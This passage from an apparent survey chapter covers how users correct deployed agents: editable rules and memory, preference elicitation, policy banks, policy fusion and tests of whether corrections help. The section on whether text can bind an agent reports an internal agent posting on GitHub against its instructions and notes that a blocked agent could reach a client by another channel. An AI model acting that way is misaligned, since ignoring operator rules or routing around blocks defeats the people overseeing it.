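*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of memory with 30 people, who each did 20 writing or visual design tasks. For some of them, a language model turned their comments and edits into step-by-step instructions for later tasks and notes about their preferences. For others, the system trained the agent's parameters on the difference between its first attempt and the final version. The success rate of first attempts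 rose by 4.5 to 12.9% with the written memory and by 4.5 to 20.9% with the training. The written memory therefore achieved a good part of what retraining did, and users could open and change it. The comparison is rough because each method had five people in each domain.

### Guidelines the user can edit

TellOnce writes rules from what the user says, while *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the rules on the screen. It helps someone organise a series of seminars, a task that involves emailing busy speakers, waiting for replies and matching people to dates. Short written guidelines, which the paper calls policies, govern the system's behaviour. For example, one policy is to give up on a speaker after three unanswered emails.

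At each step, the agent proposes a plan and highlights the guideline behind it. The user can approve the plan, change it or edit the guideline, and changes to the wording of an email carry over to later drafts. If a reply raises something the guidelines don't cover, the agent stops and asks the user. In one of the paper's examples, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, the organiser types "Zoom is allowed", and the system saves this as a guideline for every speaker. The scope problem returns here, because the organiser may have meant an exception for one professor. Unlike a hidden memory, though, the guideline is in a list where the organiser can see it and narrow it.

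Ten people used the system on two consecutive days, with language models playing the speakers. Their answers are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the AI draft emails | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Comfortable letting it draft and send them | 3 | 4.3 |
| Relied on DoubleAgents | 4.90 | 5.75 |
| Effort required | 3.20 | 1.88 |

The exception was emails asking a speaker to clarify something. Participants were no more willing to let the agent send these by itself at the end than at the start. One explained that such emails usually fall outside the guidelines, so she would want to check them.

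These are all participants' ratings, and no comparison group used an agent with hidden or fixed rules, so the ratings may only reflect people getting used to the software. The study also did not measure how often the agent obeyed a guideline after someone had edited it. In a separate test on 30 scenarios, the agent's choice of guidelines scored 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement with the guidelines users had approved, so it made enough wrong choices for the highlighting to be useful.

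Two organisers then used DoubleAgents to invite a total of 27 speakers to three real events, after rehearsing for at least two hours with simulations of the actual candidates. Both reported that DoubleAgents fitted well into their work, although real replies raised situations the rehearsals had missed and they had to keep adjusting the guidelines. They approved every action before it happened, so the deployments don't show what the guidelines would have achieved without supervision.

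### Rules that conflict or go stale

As a user adds corrections, the agent's rules conflict more often. Suppose the consultant has also told her agent to confirm every meeting by email one working day ahead. A Monday meeting with Harlow now requires an email on Friday, which the other rule forbids. Both rules are current, and she meant both of them. TellOnce instructs the agent to put the user's latest instructions above stored rules, which helps if she types "email Harlow now", but it doesn't rank one stored rule above another. She has to discover the conflict herself and then add an exception.

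A large collection of rules also makes it harder to find the right one. When *TellOnce* increased the number of stored rules from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules that the system selected for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%.

Preferences also change, and *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling this, called PAHF. If an instruction is ambiguous and the agent's notes don't help, the agent asks the user before acting. The user can object afterwards, and a language model then updates the notes. If the objection closely resembles an existing note, the model rewrites that note; otherwise, it adds a new one. This can leave contradictory notes in memory when a user words the same preference very differently the second time.

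The two kinds of feedback prevent different mistakes. Suppose a user gives the agent T tasks, of which a fraction γ are ambiguous, and changes preferences K times. The agent may ask k questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has m possible answers. Liang and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

K + γT / mᵏ

The first term counts the one mistake the agent makes after each change, before the user objects and corrects it. The second counts mistakes on ambiguous tasks where the agent's questions failed to identify what the user wanted. With T = 100, γ = 0.4, K = 2 and m = 4, and ignoring constants, one question per ambiguous task gives 2 + 40/4 = 12 mistakes and two questions give 2 + 40/16 = 4.5. More questions can't reduce the first term, because an agent that is confident but wrong doesn't know it needs to ask.

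In the experiments, forty simulated users asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects, and then their preferences changed. An agent that only asked beforehand succeeded in 54.1% of tasks before the change and 35.7% after it. An agent with no memory did better after the change, at 44.8%, because the first agent stopped asking once it had a note saying, for example, that the user liked Coke. Agents that accepted objections afterwards succeeded in roughly 70% of tasks both before and after the change. Stale notes were less harmful in a shopping task, where the agent that only asked beforehand still succeeded in 56.0% of tasks, compared with 27.0% for the agent without a memory.

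One mistake per change was enough because the simulated users saw every wrong outcome and said what was wrong with it. But if Harlow starts opening on Fridays, the consultant's agent will keep withholding emails, and she will see no mistake to correct. A rule that prohibits an action tends to become outdated without the user noticing, so it would make sense to give it an expiry date or have the agent occasionally mention that it is still applying it.

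### Whether text can bind an agent

The most serious objection to written rules is that the agent can disregard them. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal agent that had posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against its instructions. Those instructions came from the company that trained the model, so a customer who adds a rule to an agent's memory has no reason to expect better compliance.

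Obeying a rule most of the time may not be enough. If the consultant's agent obeys the Friday rule 95% of the time, independently for each email, the chance that it withholds all 30 emails to Harlow is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. That is tolerable if a stray email only looks careless, but not if it would break a legal agreement.

TellOnce makes violations rarer, but many of the checks rely on a second language model that reads the same rule and can also be wrong. In a test with 48 pieces of work, the checker made three mistakes. If it can't determine whether the agent has broken a rule, the work goes ahead. After three failed revisions, the system records the violation and delivers the work anyway.

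A stronger barrier has to sit between the agent and the outside world, as a shield does. The consultant's mail program could block any email to Harlow on a Friday, however the agent interprets its instructions. Such a barrier must cover every route to the client, because an agent blocked from sending email could still use a chat account, for example.

The barrier is also less flexible than a written rule. An agent that reads "they're closed on Fridays" can work out that an invoice can wait but a warning about a security breach can't, whereas the mail program would stop both. DoubleAgents suggests a compromise for emails like these, in which the program holds the message and shows it to the user. The consultant then makes the decision herself, but this requires her attention every Friday.

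## Finding out what the user prefers and setting the policy to match

The consultant ends up checking held emails herself because her Friday rule doesn't include how much she minds each outcome. If she could tell the system that disturbing a client on a day off is a small annoyance and hiding a security breach is a disaster, it could decide each case without her. A stated preference can be applied to situations that neither the user nor the designers have thought of, whereas correcting an action settles what the agent does in only one set of situations.

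In the gridworld's corridor, the filter on red balls left the agent stuck, with a score of −7.0. A policy trained on the user's weights would pick up the red ball there, because a score of −2.6 is better than −7.0, but would still leave it alone on the open board. The user doesn't need to give a separate rule for corridors and only has to convey that a red ball is worth −2.

The base policy has no input for this number, though, so it can't use it. To act on a preference, a system needs a policy that accepts the preference as an input, a set of policies to choose from, or a second policy to combine with the first. It also has to get the preference from the user, who may set it directly or reveal it through choices.

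### A dial for caution

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a policy with a dial. Their method, LION, is meant for industrial control, where engineers have recordings of an existing controller and don't want a new policy to experiment on the plant. Methods that learn from such recordings have a parameter for how closely the new policy must follow the old one, and nobody can tell in advance which value is best. LION leaves the choice to the user:

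1. It trains one network to imitate the old controller and several others to predict the next state and the reward.
2. It draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and gives it to the new policy along with the state. The policy then acts in a simulation made from the predictions. Where the predictions of the reward differ, LION uses the lowest.
3. It adjusts the policy to maximise the sum over time of λr − (1 − λ)d, where r is the predicted reward and d is the squared distance between the policy's action and the one the old controller would have taken.

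At λ = 0 the policy imitates the old controller, and at λ = 1 it only maximises reward. Suppose the usual action earns 0.2, and an unfamiliar one earns 1.0 at a distance of 0.4. With λ = 0.25, the usual action scores 0.05 and the unfamiliar one 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so the policy takes the usual action. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.10 and 0.30, so it takes the unfamiliar one. The switch happens at λ = 1/3.

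Swazinna and colleagues suggest starting at 0 and turning the dial up slowly, going back a step as soon as performance drops. They tried this rule with steps of 0.05 on three sets of recordings from a simulated industrial plant. For comparison, they applied a similar rule to MOPO, an earlier method that has to train a separate policy for each setting. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Old controller | Where LION's dial stopped | Return with LION | Return with MOPO |
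|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, with 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Good, with 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The rule works badly with MOPO because two policies trained separately can behave very differently even when their settings are almost the same. LION's single network learns all the settings together, so its behaviour usually changes smoothly with the setting. On 13 of 16 sets of recordings, LION matched or beat the best earlier method with at least one setting of the dial.

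No engineer used the dial in these tests, so we don't know whether people would choose the same setting as the rule. The dial also offers only one kind of change. If the gridworld recordings came from people who walked past red balls, turning λ down would make the agent avoid the balls, but it would also bring back all those people's other habits. If the recordings came from people who collected red balls, no setting would make the agent avoid them.

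### Sliders for a painting robot

Designers can offer more specific controls if they know what users will want to change. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock et al., 2024) presents ACORD, an algorithm that lets people adjust how a robot does a task while it works autonomously. Users set sliders from 0 to 1, each controlling one feature of the robot's behaviour, such as the height of a paintbrush.

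During training, ACORD moves the sliders at random, and a second network predicts each slider's position from the robot's behaviour. The robot's reward is the average of −log|prediction − k| over the sliders, where k is a slider's actual position, so the reward is higher when the robot's behaviour makes the positions easier to predict. If a slider is at 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 gives a reward of 2.3, and a prediction of 0.3 gives only 0.7. The robot gets this reward only while it makes progress on its task, and it gets a penalty if it stops making progress or fails. The penalty is meant to keep users from ruining the task with an unusual setting. In a test, a simulated walking robot avoided falling about 94% of the time under many combinations of settings.

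Sheidlower and colleagues then recruited 24 people to paint a house and a heart with a robot arm, and analysed the data from 23. The robot traced the outline, and participants varied the brush strokes using three methods. With ACORD, they used sliders to set the height and angle of the brush. With the second method, they chose one of six fixed styles before the robot started. With the third, they moved the brush with a controller while the system guessed which of the six styles they wanted and helped them towards it.

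| | ACORD | Fixed styles | Controller with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of the robot | 82% | 30% | 73% |
| Mental effort | Higher | Lowest | Higher |
| Match to the outline's shape, both drawings together | Second | Best | Third |

Most participants (83%) preferred ACORD's sliders to the fixed styles, but they showed no clear preference between the sliders and the controller. The fixed styles took much less effort, and several participants said they would be ideal for mass production. The bristles also dragged on the paper, which shifted the robot's line slightly, and people who could adjust the brush covered more of the outline than those who had picked a fixed style.

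Choosing among six styles is much like choosing from a bank of ready-trained policies, so this is some evidence that people prefer a continuous control to a short menu. But people enjoy making adjustments when the task is painting, and they may feel differently about a robot that loads the dishwasher.

Both LION and ACORD change only x in the formula a = g(s, πₖ(s, x)), so they are easy to use and undo. But someone has to build the control in before release. ACORD's designers chose the two features before training, and the robot needed about three hours of further training after the simulation. A "red balls" slider would suit the gridworld user, but users can't add one to a policy released without it.

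### Working out a preference from a choice

A user could simply type "−2" for red balls, if some policy can use the number. Designers make mistakes when they write rewards, though, and users are unlikely to do better. Comparing two options is easier. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for learning from comparisons. If option i is worth uᵢ to the user and option j is worth uⱼ, the probability that the user chooses i is

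P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

When two options are worth the same to the user, the user picks each with probability one half. As the gap in value grows, the choice becomes more predictable. The number β sets how consistent the user is. When β is 0, the answers are random, and when it is very high, the user almost always picks the better option.

Suppose a system has to estimate the value of a red ball to the gridworld user. It starts with three equally likely values, −2, 0 and 2, and the user's other weights are already known. It shows the user two routes. Route X collects a blue ball in ten steps and returns 4 − 1.0 = 3. Route Y collects a blue ball and a red one in twelve steps and returns 2.8 plus the red ball's value.

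The user prefers X. With β = 1:

| Value of a red ball | Return of X | Return of Y | Chance of choosing X | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The three values were equally likely at first, so the last column is the previous column divided by its total, 1.59. By this estimate, the user probably dislikes red balls, but indifference is still quite plausible because an indifferent user would also have a slight reason to choose X.

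### Choosing the next question

A person will answer only so many questions, so each one should teach the system as much as possible. One way to measure this is by entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and 1.58 when three values are equally likely. After the answer above, it is 1.31. To judge a possible question, the system works out how likely each answer is, updates the probabilities of the values as if that answer had been given, and averages the resulting entropies, weighted by the likelihood of each answer. The question's expected information is the current entropy minus this average.

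Routes V and W are a new pair, each ten steps long. On route V, the agent collects a green ball and gets a return of 1. On route W, it collects a blue ball and two red ones, so its return is −1, 3 or 7, depending on what a red ball is worth.

| Answer | How likely | Probabilities of −2, 0 and 2 afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers V | 0.54 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Prefers W | 0.46 | 0.15, 0.66, 0.19 | 1.26 |

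The average entropy after the answer is about 0.79 bits, so the question gives about half a bit of information. Asking about X and Y again would give about 0.2 bits, even if the second answer were independent of the first. A question about two routes without red balls would give no information here, however carefully the user answered it.

The second question is better mainly because two red balls make a bigger difference than one, and the model assumes that people answer more reliably when the difference is bigger. That assumption can fail, because a user may find a long route with five kinds of object harder to judge than a short one, even if the returns are further apart.

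PASTEL, a system by Milani and colleagues, chooses questions differently. It keeps several guesses of the user's weights. For each possible question, it works out how each answer would change every guess, then picks the question whose two answers would move the guesses in the most different directions. It also removes policies that are worse than another policy in every respect, because a user who rejects one of those reveals nothing about trade-offs.

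Choosing questions carefully made little difference in these tests. When the system picked pairs at random, the average score for how well the final policy matched the simulated user's preferences went from 0.977 to 0.971 in one environment and from 0.987 to 0.988 in the other. The system had to learn only four weights for each simulated user, who answered 20 or 40 questions. Careful selection may matter more when a person is willing to answer only three questions.

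### From probabilities to a policy

The system can use its probabilities to choose from a policy bank. It estimates what each policy would return for each possible preference and picks the one with the highest average, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the bank has these three policies, where w is the value of a red ball:

| Policy | Average return | Before any answer | After the user prefers X |
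|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks out red balls | 1 + 2w | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Takes a red ball only if it is in the way | 2 + w | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Goes round red balls where possible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At first, the average value of a red ball is 0, so the system picks the second policy. One answer lowers the average to −0.95, and the system switches to the third.

The next question is worth asking because its answer could change this choice again. If the user prefers route W, the average value of a red ball goes back up to 0.09, and the second policy is again the best. If the system had only needed to tell −2 from −4, a question might have taught it a lot without changing its choice of policy. With a small bank, a system should therefore consider whether an answer could change the choice as well as how much information the answer contains.

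### Trying policies out instead

A system can also skip the questions and let the user react to the policies themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, treat this as a problem of choosing which policy to run next. After each trial, the policy gets a score that combines its return with a penalty for every action the human supervisor disagreed with. The next policy to run is the one with the highest value of

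average score so far + β√(1/n)

where n is the number of times it has run and β here sets how much the system explores. The second term favours policies that have not had many chances. With β = 1, a policy that averaged 0.70 over 16 trials has a total of 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. One that averaged 0.55 over 4 trials has 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05, so it runs next. If it keeps scoring 0.55, the system goes back to the better policy after three more trials.

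Li and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking and running robots and on traffic lights, with five trained policies for each task. They compared it with two simpler methods, running the policy whose own training predicted the highest value and choosing a policy at random.

| Task | Highest predicted value | Random choice | This method | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
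| Hopping robot | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Walking robot | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Traffic lights | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Within about 100 trials, the method performed close to the best policy in every task. The predicted values were unreliable for two of the robots, which is a good reason to test policies in use.

However, the supervisor was another trained policy, which compared every action with its own. A trial with one of the robots lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a person in its place might have to judge 100,000 actions. A single rating per trial would be more realistic and work with the same formula. The user would still have to put up with the bad policies while the system tried them, whereas answering questions about two routes takes only time.

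The user's overrides can also guide the choice, as in the study by Solomon and colleagues.

### Combining a fixed policy with an inferred wish

When there is no bank, a system can learn a second policy from the user's feedback and combine it with the first. In *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024) ask the user to rate whole episodes recorded during the original policy's training, so the agent doesn't need to act in its environment again to learn what the user wants.

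A rating for a whole episode doesn't show which actions the user liked, so a network called an LSTM, which reads sequences, divides the credit among the steps. It estimates a value for each action by how much the action raised or lowered the expected rating. The system turns these values into an intent policy, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, and combines it with the original task policy:

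π(a) ∝ √(π_task(a) × π_intent(a))

This resembles the multiplication in policy shaping, except for the square root. If both policies give an action probability 0.7 and the alternative 0.3, multiplying them and rescaling gives 0.84, so the agent would change its behaviour even though the user wanted what it was already doing. With the square root, the probability stays at 0.7.

A fixed combination has a different problem. If the user would like the agent to visit a certain place on its way to a target, the intent policy recommends going there at every step, and the agent may never leave. Palattuparambil and colleagues therefore weaken the intent policy once the agent has done enough of what the user wanted. They keep a running total g, to which each action adds the difference between its inferred reward and the average for all the available actions. This total sets a temperature

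T = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + e^(−(g − η))))

where η is the point at which the user's wish counts as reasonably well satisfied. A higher temperature makes the intent policy's probabilities more equal, so it has less effect.

Suppose the intent policy's values are 2 for visiting the place and 0 for heading to the target, while the task policy gives these actions probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. With T_min = 1, T_max = 10 and η = 0:

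| Total so far | Temperature | Intent policy's probability of the visit | Combined probability of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The agent takes the more probable action, so it visits the place while the total is low and then heads for the target.

The adjustment mattered a lot in a simple navigation task with 20 steps:

| Policy | Steps in the preferred place | Reached the target |
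|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0.1 | 100% |
| Intent policy alone | 6.5 | 0.6% |
| Fixed combination | 3.8 | 60% |
| Adjusting combination | 1.5 | 100% |

In a driving simulation, the original policy spent 10.6 of 50 steps in a lane the user wanted to avoid. The combined policy spent fewer than 0.4 steps there at each of three settings of η, without a clear loss in driving score. In Pong, the paddle spent 56% of the time in the preferred area instead of 8%, but the average game score fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

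In the gridworld's corridor, this method might do better than the filter. Each step the agent took without picking up the red ball would add to the total and reduce the influence of the user's wish, until the base policy took the ball and went on to the goal. But the total doesn't depend on whether there is another way round, so an agent that spent long enough beside a red ball on the open board might pick that one up too.

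These results also depend on very good feedback. The simulated user rated 2,000 episodes by counting exactly how often the agent had met the preference. Palattuparambil and colleagues acknowledge that people would get tired, would label far fewer episodes, and might rate an episode differently depending on what they had just seen. In their early tests, performance was worse with fewer labels. The developer would also have to supply the training recordings, since an ordinary user wouldn't have them. The method only works with a limited set of distinct actions, which rules out most of the robot policies described earlier.

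### Asking while policies are still in training

PASTEL asks its questions during training, when the answers can still shape the policies. Its policies are decision trees, and the preferences concern the tree as a whole, such as how much reward it earns, how deep it is and whether it uses a certain feature. These are things a user or regulator might care about when they have to read and check a policy. The procedure is:

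1. Train a neural network on the task, then copy its behaviour into decision trees of various sizes.
2. Show the user two trees, and use the Bradley–Terry model to update the guesses of the user's weights.
3. Breed new trees that score well under those guesses, by swapping branches between trees and making random changes.
4. Repeat until the questions run out.

This isn't a way to correct a released policy, but the experiments are useful for judging policy banks. Milani and colleagues ran a version that could only choose among the initial trees, which is what a system with a fixed bank has to do. They compared it with the full method and with a version that asked all its questions first and bred new trees only at the end. A score of 1 means the best match to the user's preferences that the researchers could find by running the same search with the true weights:

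| Version | Pole-balancing task | Driving task with potholes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Initial trees only | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| All questions first, new trees at the end | 0.99 | 0.72 |

A fixed bank did fairly well in both tasks, though clearly worse than the full method. The 0.72 figure is surprising. Milani and colleagues think the initial trees in the driving task were too poor for comparisons between them to show what the user wanted. Breeding from the wrong weights then produced trees that matched the user less well than those already in the bank. This suggests that a system should build a new policy for someone only after asking about options similar to ones they would like.

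All the users were simulated, with 35 sets of weights. Comparing two decision trees may be much harder for people than for a program.

### Many small decisions

What people want from a website or a report is more complex than a weight for red balls. They may not know which decisions need to be made, and may not understand the options. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) break the user's request into a tree of small decisions before a language model starts work.

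In the test case, a user types something like "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the task into branches, such as the main functions and the design, and divides these into smaller topics. For each smaller topic, it asks the user to choose from or rank a few options. The user can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system then summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree, so that earlier choices affect later questions. When it has covered every topic, a language model writes a detailed description of the website from the collected preferences. The preferences change only the text the model receives.

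Zhou and colleagues took 37 real websites and wrote a full description of each to represent what the user really wanted. A language model played the user, knowing this description but behaving like a non-expert. The score is the proportion of the requirements that the final document satisfied, as judged by another model:

| Model writing the document | No questions | Open-ended conversation | Tree of decisions |
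|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from comparing the last two figures in the bottom row. With Claude, the tree did only slightly better than asking no questions. Open-ended conversation did worse than no questions for two of the three models, though the "no questions" documents came from coding tools built around the models, which may account for some of that difference.

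The simulated user could answer well because it had the full description to consult. A real person often forms a preference only after seeing an example, like the web users who thought of a brand of toothpaste partway through the task. Asking such a person "Should visitors be able to rate recipes?" might create a preference rather than reveal one. This can help the user, but the score wouldn't measure that benefit.

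Asking the user to make small decisions would work well for the consultant's sentence about Fridays. Her system could ask "This client or all clients?" and "This Friday or every Friday?", and her two answers would settle which of the four rules she meant.

### When preferences change

The calculations above treat the value of a red ball as fixed, so old answers count as much as new ones. Suppose the user preferred X and then V, which put the probability of −2 at 0.92 and of 2 at 0.0004. The user then starts to like red balls and chooses Y every time the system offers X and Y. It takes nine such answers for 2 to become the most likely value.

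The usual remedy is to assume that preferences sometimes change. Before each new answer, the system can move a little probability from the likely values to the unlikely ones. If it assumes a 5% chance that the user's preference has been redrawn from the three values, it needs only three answers in the same example. However, it can never become quite as certain about a user whose preference stays the same, and may ask more questions than necessary.

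Neither version helps if the system has stopped asking, as happened in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Palattuparambil and colleagues say their method doesn't capture changing preferences, and Milani and colleagues also assume fixed preferences.

Users sometimes have no lasting preference. In the painting study, some participants moved both sliders quickly to make a particular brush stroke. Averaging their settings would have produced a dull painting. Controls like ACORD's suit this kind of task better because they don't rely on predicting what the user will want next.

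### When answers mislead the model

The Bradley–Terry model allows only for random mistakes. Its estimate can also be wrong when the user is perfectly consistent. Someone who is indifferent to red balls should prefer X to Y, because 3 is more than 2.8. If the system asks ten times and this person chooses X every time, the model with β = 1 assigns a probability of more than 99% to their disliking red balls. Under the model, an indifferent person would choose Y almost half the time because the routes are so close in value, so the lack of Y answers counts as evidence of dislike.

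A higher β would reduce the problem, but it would make the system give careless answers too much weight. Varying the questions is safer. Asking the user to choose between routes V and W would expose the mistake quickly, since an indifferent user would choose W, which returns 3 instead of 1.

Tests with simulated users can't show how serious this is, because the simulated answers usually follow the same formula the system uses. Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL at three levels, which they call easy (β = 10), medium (β = 30) and hard (β = 50). But in their formula a higher β makes answers more consistent, so the "hard" setting should contain the fewest mistakes. So these tests don't show that PASTEL copes with inconsistent people.

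### When nothing in the bank fits

Li and colleagues point out that their method, which chooses the best policy from a bank, can't make up for a poor set of candidates. In that case they suggest fine-tuning, which is a form of retraining.

Covering more preferences takes many more policies. To offer three values for red balls, developers need only three policies. If they also offer three values each for blue balls, green balls and lava, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and with five values each there are 625. Many of these combinations would lead to the same behaviour, so fewer policies could be enough, but someone would have to find out which combinations those are. The experiments with MOPO also suggest that separately trained policies with similar settings may differ in ways nobody intended.

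The system can be confident even when there is a gap in the bank or in the list of preferences it considers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the user's reason is missing from the list, another explanation will come out as most likely. Suppose the gridworld user only objects to red balls near the lava, because picking them up looks dangerous. None of the values −2, 0 and 2 describes that preference. If the system's questions involve routes near the lava, it will become confident in −2 and choose the policy that avoids red balls everywhere. An option to reject both routes and say why would at least let the user mention the lava.

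## Checking whether a correction helped

A system that chooses a policy for the gridworld user may choose badly, and a filter, a stored sentence or an edit to the weights can also do more harm than good. After any correction, the user has to decide whether to keep it. Solomon and colleagues write the question as

Vᴴ(π_new) > Vᴴ(π_old)

where Vᴴ is, as before, the expected return by the user's reward, here averaged over all the situations the agent is likely to meet, weighted by how often they come up.

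A correction can improve the agent's behaviour locally, on one kind of board, without improving it in general, on average over all boards. Suppose a correction makes the agent take the preferred route on the open board, which gains the user 5.3, but leaves it stuck in the corridor, which loses the user 4.4. If one board in ten is a corridor, the average gain is 0.9 × 5.3 − 0.1 × 4.4 = 4.3. If six in ten are corridors, the average is a loss of 0.5. A user who checks only the open board sees a gain of 5.3 in both cases.

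An average can hide a rare disaster. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a stricter standard, which requires

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε in every state s

where V* is the best value that any policy could achieve by the human's reward and ε is the largest acceptable shortfall. With ε = 1, the agent that gets stuck in the corridor fails, however rare corridors are.

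### Showing where two policies disagree

Separate summaries of the old and new policies may not help the user much. Both gridworld policies avoid lava, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably choose clips of lava for both. Amitai and Amir, in *I Don’t Think So*, instead look for states in which two policies choose different actions. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, needs a simulator that can go back to an earlier state:

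1. One policy, the leader, plays. At every step, the program asks the other policy what it would do.
2. When the two disagree, the other policy plays on alone for a few steps and the program records where it ends up. The program then returns to the disagreement and carries on with the leader.
3. After ten episodes the policies swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.
4. The program ranks the disagreements and shows the top five for each leader, with both agents on the screen at once.

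The ranking has to ignore disagreements that don't matter. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore compares the last states the two policies reach:

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here V(s) is the sum of the two policies' own estimates of the value of state s, each rescaled from 0 to 1. If one policy ends in a state rated 0.9 and 0.8, and the other in a state rated 0.4 and 0.3, the importance is |1.7 − 0.7| = 1.0. The formula doesn't use the user's reward.

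In the first of two studies, 74 people compared agents that played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw the disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. HIGHLIGHTS viewers tended to distrust the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping indecisively between logs.

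The second study is closer to our user's situation because its agents had different rewards. They drove on a motorway, and their rewards favoured behaviour such as keeping a distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane. Forty-five people judged which agent in a pair showed more of a given trait. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one of the two pairs, but Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to an unlucky set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. For one question about the other pair, disagreement clips did worse, though not significantly. In those clips, the agent rewarded for having a clear lane happened to have one, so it drove fast and seemed to give distance less priority.

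There is therefore good evidence that the method can identify the more skilful of two agents, but much weaker evidence that it can show how their preferences differ. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on the method by comparing the outcomes that two policies reach after they disagree, to show what each prefers.

### Five rounds of corrections

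Nobody in those studies had tried to change an agent. Solomon and colleagues tested whether people can judge the effect of their own corrections. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the data from 280. Participants learned the gridworld's rules and the score for each kind of ball, passed a quiz and played three practice games. They then went through five rounds:

1. The participant watched the agent play on a board.
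2. The participant went back over the episode and, wherever the agent had chosen badly, entered a better action.
3. The system proposed one of its ready-trained policies as an update.
4. The system announced the update, and most participants saw the old and new policies side by side.
5. Those participants accepted or rejected the update.

To choose the update, the system counted, for each candidate policy π,

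Agree(π) = the number of corrected states in which π's most likely action is the one the participant entered

and took the policy with the highest count. This simple rule ignores everything the participant was happy with. Suppose the agent takes 13 steps and the participant corrects 3 of them. Policy A matches all 3 corrections, but would have acted differently on 6 of the other 10 steps. Policy B matches 2 corrections and would have kept all 10. The rule picks A. It also gives a correction that saves one step as much weight as one that keeps the agent out of lava.

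Participants saw the change in one of four ways:

| Group | People | What they saw | Could they reject the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed | No |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected | Yes |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a board drawn at random from 18 | Yes |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | Yes |

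Microsoft's design guidelines advise telling users when an AI system adds or updates its capabilities. The control group got such a notice, which contained no information they could use to judge the update.

### Better here, worse elsewhere

The control group's updates took effect automatically, so they show how good the selection rule was by itself. The new policy was better on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, but better on average across the 18 boards in only 65%. At least 9% of the updates therefore helped on the corrected board but not on average across all 18. This is unsurprising, because the system had picked each policy to match corrections made on that board.

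Participants who saw the same board again were the best at judging whether the agent had improved there. Those who saw the salient contrast were the best at judging whether it had improved in general, significantly ahead of the other three groups. The two groups differed most in these cases:

| Correct choices | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
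| Harmful updates, judged across the 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

Participants who saw the same board again accepted 58% of the harmful updates, although Solomon and colleagues had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. But these participants may have judged sensibly, because a policy that is worse in general can be better on the corrected board, which was the only one they saw.

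The statistical tests probably make these comparisons look more certain than they are. For groups of 62 and 73 people, the test statistic can't exceed 62 × 73 = 4,526, but the paper reports 24,771 for the comparison of general judgements. The tests must have counted each judgement separately, as if each person's five rounds came from five different people. The 30-percentage-point gap for harmful updates is still large.

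### Trusting the final agent

After the fifth round, participants chose whether they or their agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02), but not with the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078).

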